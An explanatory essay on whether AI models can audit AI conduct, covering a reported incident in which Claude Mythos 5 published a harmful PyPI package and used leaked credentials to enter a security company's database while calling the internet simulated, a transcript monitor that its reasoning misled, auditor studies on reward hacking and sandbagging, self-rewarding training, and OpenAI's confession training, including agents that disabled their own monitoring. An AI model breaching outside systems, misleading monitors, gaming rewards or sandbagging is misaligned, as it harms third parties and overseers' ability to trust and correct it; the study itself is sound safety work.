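Anthropic was most concerned about an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site where Python programmers share and download software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model mostly described the internet as simulated.

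Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the event, would have caught this. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

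Hiding the reasoning would not always help. In another incident, an unreleased research model attacked an outside company and eventually recognised that the company was real. The monitor would have caught that attack, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, since the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. The monitor would therefore have missed one of the two incidents whether or not it saw the reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have someone review any transcript where the verdicts differ, though this would cost about twice as much.

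People had also believed Claude's account. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

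One reason for the change was an experiment in which Anthropic edited the record and re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said so, or at least hedged, from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Only an outright statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The experiment suggests that the model's belief that the internet was simulated explains much less of the attack than the transcript implies. An auditor who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that Mythos 5 attacked because of that belief.

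### Claude's review of a risk report

Anthropic has also had Claude review what the company says about Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review that Anthropic published with its August 2026 report on the risks from its models. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The model took 24 minutes to answer.

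Mythos 5 began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for excluding data, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training data.
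- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about alignment, although it could have published an outline.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

The declaration discloses the conflict but doesn't remove it. The criticisms show that Mythos 5 was willing to say things its developer might not welcome, but we can't tell how much it missed, because nobody had an independent list of the draft's faults to compare with its answer.

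Within weeks, it emerged that one monitor, part of the monitoring described in the risk report, would have missed Mythos 5's own attack. None of the three criticisms that The Next Web lists is about this monitor. That was not necessarily leniency, because Anthropic may not yet have tested the monitor on that attack, and a reviewer who can only read a company's records can't find results from a test that hasn't been run.

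### Transcripts with known answers

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, followed up on METR's doubts about its analysts by testing several models on transcripts from MALT, a METR collection of agents' work on programming and research tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. The models tested as auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

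When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught one easy case, in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass, and explained in its chain of thought what this would achieve.

The sandbagging result may not apply to real incidents. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task, then edited the instruction out of the reasoning that auditors read. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different signs, or write arguments for its innocence as Mythos 5 did.

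Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these rates would catch 80 of them and flag 495 that contain none, so only about one flag in seven would be right. On the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, a 5% rate would produce about 460,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not yet suitable where an auditor has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

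Known answers make that kind of estimate possible because they let investigators correct for the auditor's mistakes:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 575 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 5.75%. The formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1%, which is correct. Without the correction, an investigator would think sandbagging was almost six times as common as it is. But the formula works only if both rates hold for the new transcripts. When Anthropic's monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, the share of actions it flagged fell from half to 1%, so a detection rate from one set of transcripts could be badly wrong for another.

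Hall and Thompson left for later work whether models judge other models from their own company more leniently. They also couldn't test Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, which refused to label the transcripts under METR's original prompt. METR had a similar problem with Sol until OpenAI turned off its filters for hacking content. A developer that wants to use a particular model as an auditor may first have to loosen that model's safeguards.

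### Favour to itself or belief in a good argument

Sol may have excused the agent with the stolen credentials because it favoured models like itself, or because it would accept a plausible explanation from any agent. Either could also explain why the monitor let Mythos 5's actions pass.

The monitor's results suggest that it was lenient mostly because it believed the reasoning's claim of a simulation, rather than because it favoured Claude. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose about fiftyfold, even though the author and the monitor were still both Claude models. If the monitor simply favoured Claude, it should have been lenient in both versions. It also flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during another of the attacks. Opus 4.7 had openly recognised that its target was a real company, so its reasoning contained no claim of a simulation.

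This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's style is likely to be most recognisable in its chain of thought. By removing the chain of thought, Anthropic took away both the argument and most of the clues to who was writing. The label test Anthropic runs on its graders has the opposite limitation, since it changes the author's name but not the reasoning.

METR also worried that its analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. This too would fit better with the analysts believing what the agents wrote than with favouring them, because the exaggeration would make the attack look more alarming. An analyst protecting related models would have had more reason to play the attack down.

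The surrounding story can greatly affect how Mythos 5 interprets its own evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result from the attack, by itself, to a new instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The new instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and left 27% unclassified. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new instances had to answer a direct question, but the unclassified results are far too few to explain the difference.

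The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the longer conversation stopped it from doing so. An auditor that reads the whole transcript may accept the same account of events along with the evidence. An auditor that sees only fragments avoids that account but may not be able to tell what the agent was trying to do.

Anthropic also paused the record of the attack at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but this share later fell to nearly zero. The software twice replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary. The share fell after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so shortening the record did not reliably make the model more or less candid. In another test, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm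 in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. A model's account of its past conduct can therefore depend on who it thinks will read the answer.

Anthropic came closest to testing whether models favour themselves in an experiment with nine Claude models. Each model received three of the incident transcripts up to a harmful step, presented as though it had taken that step itself, and was asked whether the reasoning so far was biased. Mythos 5 reported bias in its own transcript only about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of all, while Opus 4.6 reported bias in the same transcript nearly every time.

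Mythos 5 also had a low rate of finding bias in the research model's transcript, at about 37%. Favouritism toward its own transcript therefore seems to explain at most 14 of the missing percentage points, and even those may come from differences between the two incidents. By contrast, when the research model was questioned separately, it at least partly acknowledged its own bias every time.

The newest models in the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, admitted bias 100% of the time, or close to it, on every transcript. This is encouraging, but such questions can be leading. In one published example, Anthropic told the research model that it had explained away inconvenient results and asked whether that was biased. A model that agrees with every accusation would also score 100%, so the test needs some transcripts with sound reasoning.

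The same test suggests another explanation for the monitor's failure. Anthropic asked the nine models whether the systems in the transcripts were real. For the two attacks that involved talk of a simulation, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were the least likely to say yes, at rates of about 0 to 22%, compared with 65% and 79% for Mythos 5.1. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the attack because it tends to make the same mistake as Mythos 5, as related models often do. A different model might not have accepted the same argument.

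To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give auditors from several companies the same transcripts with known faults, once with the reasoning and once without it. The invented figures below show the share of faults an auditor would miss if only one explanation were true.

| Cause | Own transcript, with reasoning | Own transcript, without | Another company's, with reasoning | Another company's, without |
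|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour to itself | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Belief in the argument | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

If both causes applied, the auditor would miss more faults in its own transcripts and also miss more when it could read the reasoning. Shared mistakes could produce the same figures as favouritism, so the experimenter would need transcripts in which other models had made the same mistakes, much as Roytburg and colleagues paired a judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers.

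Having another model restate the reasoning in its own words would also help. If the auditor then caught the faults, it had probably missed them earlier because the style was familiar, whereas if it still missed them, the cause was probably the argument itself.

Outsiders could start some of this work now, because Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack. They can give it to other companies' models, with and without the reasoning, and compare what the models flag.

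## Training a model on its own criticism

A model that audits a transcript too leniently lets a fault through once, but if its verdicts are also used in training, the next version can learn to repeat the fault. Most of the methods below judge finished answers, but a few, including DeepSeek's, also judge written reasoning.

A typical round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
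2. The same model, or a copy of it, criticises each answer and gives it a score.
3. Software turns the scores into a signal. It may pair the best answer with the worst, or give each answer a reward equal to its score minus the group's average.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the answers that did well and less likely to write the others.

In an older approach, which needs no scores, the model rewrites its answer in response to the criticism and is then trained to give the rewritten answer straight away.

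### Criticism as a source of better examples

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests likely to draw harmful replies. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The team then uses a prewritten instruction to have the model identify how its last reply was harmful, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Given a second instruction to rewrite the reply, the model advises against the idea. The team ran this cycle four times on each of about 183,000 requests, picking one of 16 written principles at random each time, and then trained a pretrained model on the revised replies.

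The instruction assumed that the reply was harmful, which left the model little room to be lenient. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when asked to rewrite the reply without critiquing it first, so the critiques probably contributed little to their revisions.

In the next stage, the newly trained model wrote two replies to each request, and a separate "feedback model" chose the less harmful one. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model without the assistant training, so it was related to the model that wrote the replies but not identical to it. Its choices were used to train a scoring model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback. With too much training,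 the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests.

A model may also notice that an answer is bad without being able to say why. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured this gap. They trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and describe a flaw in writing. To compare judging flaws with describing them, they used each skill to choose between two answers by the same model. One method relied on the model's yes-or-no judgement, and the other on how serious its written critique was, once a person or a program had confirmed that the critique was valid.

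Suppose half of a model's answers are good. Picking at random from a pair of answers gives a good one 50% of the time, and perfect picking gives one 75% of the time, because a quarter of the pairs contain no good answer. If picking by the model's judgement gives a good answer 65% of the time and picking by its critiques gives one 60% of the time, the gap is 5 points.

Judgement did better than critique on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries stayed about the same in larger models. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might guess from the writing style that a summary probably has faults without knowing any of them, so some of the gap may not come from knowledge the model leaves out of its critiques. Still, training only on the written criticism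 can miss faults that the model's own score would have caught.

### One model as author and scorer

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write answers and score them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For each new request, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The team paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and discarded ties. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model more likely to write the higher-scoring answer in each pair and less likely to write the lower-scoring one.

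After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that it was getting better at judging as well as writing. But people wrote the answers in that ranking test, so the test doesn't show how well the model judged its own answers. Khullar and colleagues found that stored examples can make a self-monitor look much better than it is.

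The model's answers also became more than twice as long on average, and judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. The model improved little in mathematics and reasoning, and its accuracy on a standard set of school word problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. But when the researchers compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, they too preferred the later versions. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work.

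### When a bonus for authorship cancels out

Under the scoring instructions, one of the five points was for answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. All four candidates came from the same assistant, so this point probably had little effect on their ranking, though an answer by a person might have lost it.

The same applies to any bonus a judge gives to work because it is the judge's own. Suppose a model writes four answers, and a fair judge would give the two right ones 8 (+3) and 6 (+1) out of ten and the two wrong ones 4 (−1) and 2 (−3). These scores are invented, and the figure in parentheses is the reward, which is the score minus the group's average.

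| Answer | Fair judge | 2 extra points for every answer | 3 extra points for wrong answers | 5 extra points for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 8 (+3) | 10 (+3) | 8 (+1.5) | 8 (+0.5) |
| B (right) | 6 (+1) | 8 (+1) | 6 (−0.5) | 6 (−1.5) |
| C (wrong) | 4 (−1) | 6 (−1) | 7 (+0.5) | 9 (+1.5) |
| D (wrong) | 2 (−3) | 4 (−3) | 5 (−1.5) | 7 (−0.5) |

Adding two points to every answer's score also raises the average by two, so every reward stays the same. Adding three points to only the wrong answers shrinks the average gap between right and wrong answers from 4 points to 1, and training now encourages the wrong answer C and discourages the right answer B. A method that uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would still get this case right, because it would pair A with D. If the wrong answers got five extra points, it would pair C with B and teach the model to prefer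 the wrong answer.

In symbols, let the judge's score for answer i be qᵢ + b + uᵢ, where q is the score it deserves, b is the same for every answer and u varies. Writing q̄ and ū for the group averages,

reward for answer i = (qᵢ − q̄) + (uᵢ − ū)

The equal bonus b has dropped out, but u remains. The coding judges added a u when they inflated the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones.

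Familiarity also adds a bonus, u, because some of a model's own answers are more predictable to it than others. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the extreme case, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. The bonus does harm when the model is confident in a wrong answer. But if the model is usually right when it is confident, the bonus widens the gap between right and wrong answers, and the paper cites experiments in which such rewards beat trained scoring models on reasoning tasks.

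An equal bonus can still matter if the scale has a pass mark or a ceiling. With a pass mark of 5, two extra points let answer C pass. On a scale that ends at 5, one extra point turns scores of 4 and 5 into a tie, so a method that discards ties can't use the pair. The bonus also matters if some candidates come from other models.

*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound recordings, comes close to the pure case. A copy of the model compares each chain of reasoning with the others it wrote for the same question. For K chains,

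self-critique reward for chain k = (1 / (K − 1)) × sum of its results against the other chains

Every comparison sets the model's own work against its own work, so authorship alone can't favour either side.

Some evidence suggests that self-judging can work well in training. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned almost as much from its own verdicts on open-ended questions as from those of much larger judges, including Qwen3-30B. This would be expected if the effect of authorship cancels out. But small models showed little self-preference in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, so the result is weaker evidence about large ones.

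### How overrating grows when a model revises its own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their work as they revise it:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

In each of ten rounds, the models criticised their answers, rewrote them, and kept a new version only if they gave it a higher score. For translations from Yoruba into English, a graduate student marked 50 outputs per model from the start and from the end, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, Gemini by 9.6 and then 17.6, and GPT-3.5 by 19.6 and then 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved.

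In one example, the original sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored the translation −11. Two rewrites later, the translation still described diabetic rats and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

Some of this growth would happen even with an unbiased judge, because keeping the highest-scoring version favors versions the judge overrated. Suppose a judge's score for each version is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The average error for a single version is zero. But if the judge scores four equally good versions and keeps the highest, the winning score is 1.75 too high on average, because in 15 cases out of 16 at least one version is scored too high.

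Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they imitated the candidate-picking step of self-rewarding training. When they increased the number of candidate translations from 1 to 32, overrating rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points for Llama 2 7B and from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral.

Random error can't be the whole explanation, since the models overrated their translations before any selection. They also favored their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated 100 translations by an outside system. After rewriting those translations in their own words, the models rated them as better, although their quality had fallen.

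None of these experiments changed the models' weights. They show that as a model selects more strictly, its scores increasingly overstate the quality of the examples it would choose for its training. The models are also several generations old, and the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after about five rounds.

### Training on verdicts that nobody checks

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered school word problems and accepted or rejected each of its answers without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the accepted answers. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

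Zhou had kept accuracy that low on purpose, by suppressing the model's reasoning. If a is the share of answers that are right, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × F − a × M

The difference can never be larger than 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy, so a model that is nearly always right can overrate itself only slightly. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the difference after training was only about 9 points. The risk is greater on problems at the limit of a model's ability, which are the ones developers most want to train on.

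Little of the inflation was favouritism, because other judges also accepted the trained model's mistakes. Google's Gemma accepted 92% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 76% before training, and Llama accepted 57%, up from 48%. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55%. Training had produced mistakes that look right to most models, so using a judge from another company would not have been enough. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the judge did not become more lenient and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

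A simple change to the judge's instructions worked much better than a panel. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and it accepted no wrong answers in three runs.

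This fix depends on the judge being more accurate than the writer. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the writer, with its reasoning suppressed, solved 20%. The fix would not help a judge that makes the same mistake as the writer, and Jin and colleagues found that models often repeat their mistakes when they solve a problem again. In Zhou's tests on code, committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

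In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of an unequal bonus by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning arithmetic. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. They then studied a common form of self-reward, in which the model's most frequent answer counts as correct. If seven of ten attempts agree on a wrong answer and two are right, this method gives the wrong reward to nine of the ten. Most of the rewards they studied came from such votes rather than written criticism, though rewards from a judge could also closely follow the model's confidence when it was wrong.

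*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted a known bias in a judge so that it gave extra credit to answers that praised themselves. The models in training learned to exploit the bias on both sets of tasks. Their performance fell from 33.3 without the bias to 23.7 with it on one set, and from 47.4 to 36.1 on the other. A planted preference for a certain tone had no such effect on one of the sets, perhaps because the model hardly ever wrote in that tone. This fits the invented scores above, because training can only pick up a bias that changes some candidates' scores more than others'.

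### A proof writer, a verifier and a check on the verifier

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) keeps self-criticism in training but ties it to marks from human experts. The goal was a model that could write mathematical proofs. Rewarding correct final answers was not enough, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer.

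The researchers first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it is fatally flawed. To get training data, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's.

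This left a loophole, since a verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score but invent the faults. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses and used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. After the team added the meta-verifier's verdict to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, both quality figures are the meta-verifier's own ratings, which the verifier was being trained to raise.

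Next, the team trained a proof writer, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked the writer to produce a proof and grade it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could fix those flaws once something else pointed them out. This resembles Tsui's finding with planted errors, but the verifier had special training in finding faults, so this is not a clean test of leniency.

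The solution was to reward the writer for grading itself accurately. It writes a proof and then an analysis of the proof in the verifier's format, and receives

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × analysis quality

The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification scores the quality of the analysis. A reply in the wrong format gets no reward. The table shows the reward when the analysis gets the highest quality score.

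| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model that writes a proof gets the most reward by giving it the same score as the verifier, whatever the proof's quality. If it calls every proof correct, it loses reward on each flawed one, so a bonus for its own work no longer cancels out, and training discourages it. Proving the theorem still brings more reward than admitting failure, so training also encourages the model to find and repair faults before it finishes.

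The formula rewards the writer for agreeing with the verifier, which is not always honest. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 gets 0.76 instead of the 1.00 it could get by agreeing. Training can therefore teach the writer to overlook the same flaws as the verifier.

As the proof writer improved, the team needed labels for new, harder proofs to keep the verifier ahead of it. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and meta-verification checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough confirmed analyses gave the same lowest score, that score became the label. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human marking, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in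 spot checks.

Repeated readings work well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects, but they don't help with faults it can never detect. A verifier with a 5% chance of detecting a fault in one reading has a 96% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 independent readings.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best until one passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. The same model did all the writing and checking. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it hadn't fully solved, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs.

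These marks came from outside the training loop, so they are strong evidence that a model can learn to audit its own written reasoning well enough to improve it. They don't show that the model judged its own proofs as strictly as proofs by others. Shao and colleagues also don't report how the model would have performed without the reward for accurate self-grading.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of such a reward. It trained one model to reason and criticise its reasoning as it went. After training on examples alone, 4% of the model's verdicts were negative, when 29% should have been. Rewarding only correct answers helped a little, but rewarding accurate critiques as well raised the figure to 21%.

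*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) alternates between training the whole response and training only the part where the model predicts an outside judge's score. The second phase doesn't train the answer itself, so it corrects the model's predictions without also teaching it to write whatever is easiest to score. The method needed only 160 training examples.

### What is missing without an answer key

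An outside check fixes the difference between right and wrong answers, which a biased judge could otherwise shrink or reverse. *AudioRSI* combines the two sources:

total reward = outcome reward + α × self-critique reward

If both rewards run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5, a right answer gets at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.5, however biased the critic is. The critic can still misjudge two chains of reasoning that reach the same answer, and nothing outside the model corrects that error. This matters for auditing reasoning because a lucky guess and a sound argument get the same outcome reward.

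Open-ended questions may have no outcome to check. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback on such questions. Taking six votes raised the model's score on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge responses, from 87.0 to 89.6. Voting can correct random errors, but not a preference or misconception that affects every vote.

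Games give agents an outside score, and *S3Gym* (2026) used it to check agents' ratings of their own moves. The ratings were only partly reliable, and less so when success depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy. Agents that rated single moves more accurately did not consistently improve more, because they also had to turn the feedback into better strategies.

A developer without an answer key can have people rate a small sample of answers in every round and keep those ratings out of training. If the model's scores for itself rise while the human ratings stay flat, it is probably learning to raise its scores without improving its answers. Zhou's comparison with a hidden answer key works the same way. Human ratings are harder to get for an agent's conduct, because someone has to find out what the agent did. This makes it attractive to reward models for honestly reporting their own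 misconduct.

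## Training a model to confess

Agents sometimes give false accounts of their own conduct. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October 2026 incident in which one of OpenAI's agents did so. In December 2025, OpenAI had proposed training models to admit misconduct in a separate report, which it calls a confession. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, by Joglekar and colleagues, sets out the method, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarises it.

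The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to report on that answer. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer followed each. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model noted that exact counts would be hard and decided to approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a grader that the counts were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

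### Why the rewards are separate

During training, the answer earns a reward for being correct, helpful, safe and so on. The confession earns a separate reward for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession changes the answer's reward, so admitting a fault doesn't lower it.

In a made-up example, a model has cheated on a coding task and fooled the grader, which gave it a reward of 1. An honest confession has an 80% chance of satisfying the judge that scores confessions, and a denial has a 50% chance.

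| | Expected total if it admits cheating | Expected total if it denies cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| An admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model does better by admitting that it cheated. If it lost the answer's reward by admitting this, it would do better by lying. Confession rewards are also kept out of the answer's training, because otherwise a model might learn to cheat in obvious ways so that it had something easy to confess. But the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training on confessions could still change the answers indirectly.

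Another language model scores the confession on whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the confessing model has disclosed its uncertainties. The judge sees the answer but not the chain of thought, and it has no answer key. OpenAI points out that if it knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, it could penalise the model directly and wouldn't need a confession.

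A judge without an answer key can be wrong, so the model could learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier. Let p be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and q the chance that it accepts a false one. Honesty pays whenever

p > q

On a hard coding task, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it learns to cheat. Even if it could also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, confessing honestly would earn more reward on average as long as the judge accepted more than half of honest confessions. The judge should be able to do this, because a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and the judge has to check only that one claim.

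The condition is harder to meet when the fault is subtle. If the judge would miss well-hidden sabotage 99% of the time and misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time, then q is 0.99 and p is 0.95, so the model does better by leaving the sabotage out of its confession. A penalty for omissions could reverse this, but here it would have to be more than four times the normal reward, because the judge would catch only 1% of omissions.

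### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, which were designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, disobedience and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misconduct that it failed to admit must be higher:

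share of misconduct missed = 4.4% / share of cases with misconduct

If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to admit 22% of its misconduct. If it misbehaved in 60%, it failed to admit about 7%.

False confessions seem to have been a smaller problem. When the model had not misbehaved, it usually denied misconduct or didn't mention any, even before confession training. Barak and colleagues found that a newer version of the training changed this only slightly.

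The training made a clearer difference when the model had misbehaved. A separate judge, told what misconduct to look for in each test, sorted the confessions by how fully they admitted it. After training, the model more often said that the misconduct had made it fail an objective, and less often said it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened.

The results apparently got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most cases counted as misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But for someone investigating an agent, the motive can matter more than the wrong answers, since it distinguishes sabotage from a lack of skill.

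OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. It trained a model on the word-count task, using the same weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the judge with false word counts, so its answers seemed to improve while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

This result is the best evidence for the claim that honesty is easier than deception, since both rewards came from the same weak judge. But unlike subtle sabotage, a wrong word count is easy to verify once the model points it out. The team also didn't train a model on the same task without the confession reward. A model that learns a trick may get better at describing it anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession training.

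### Hiding a fault and not knowing about it

A model may leave a fault out of its confession because it is hiding the fault or because it hasn't noticed it. Rewarding honesty can discourage hiding, but a model that hasn't noticed a fault needs to get better at finding them.

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about GPT-5 Thinking, but it is weaker evidence about the training, because the team found no deliberate omissions before the training either. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but not necessarily a reason to lie about it afterwards. The training may therefore have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest. More thorough reports would still be useful, but they are not evidence that the method works on a model that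 is trying to hide something.

For some tasks, an experimenter could separate the two causes. On the word-count task, for example, the experimenter could require the model to number every word before writing its confession. If the model then admitted the error, it probably hadn't checked before. If it still claimed success after producing the correct count, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

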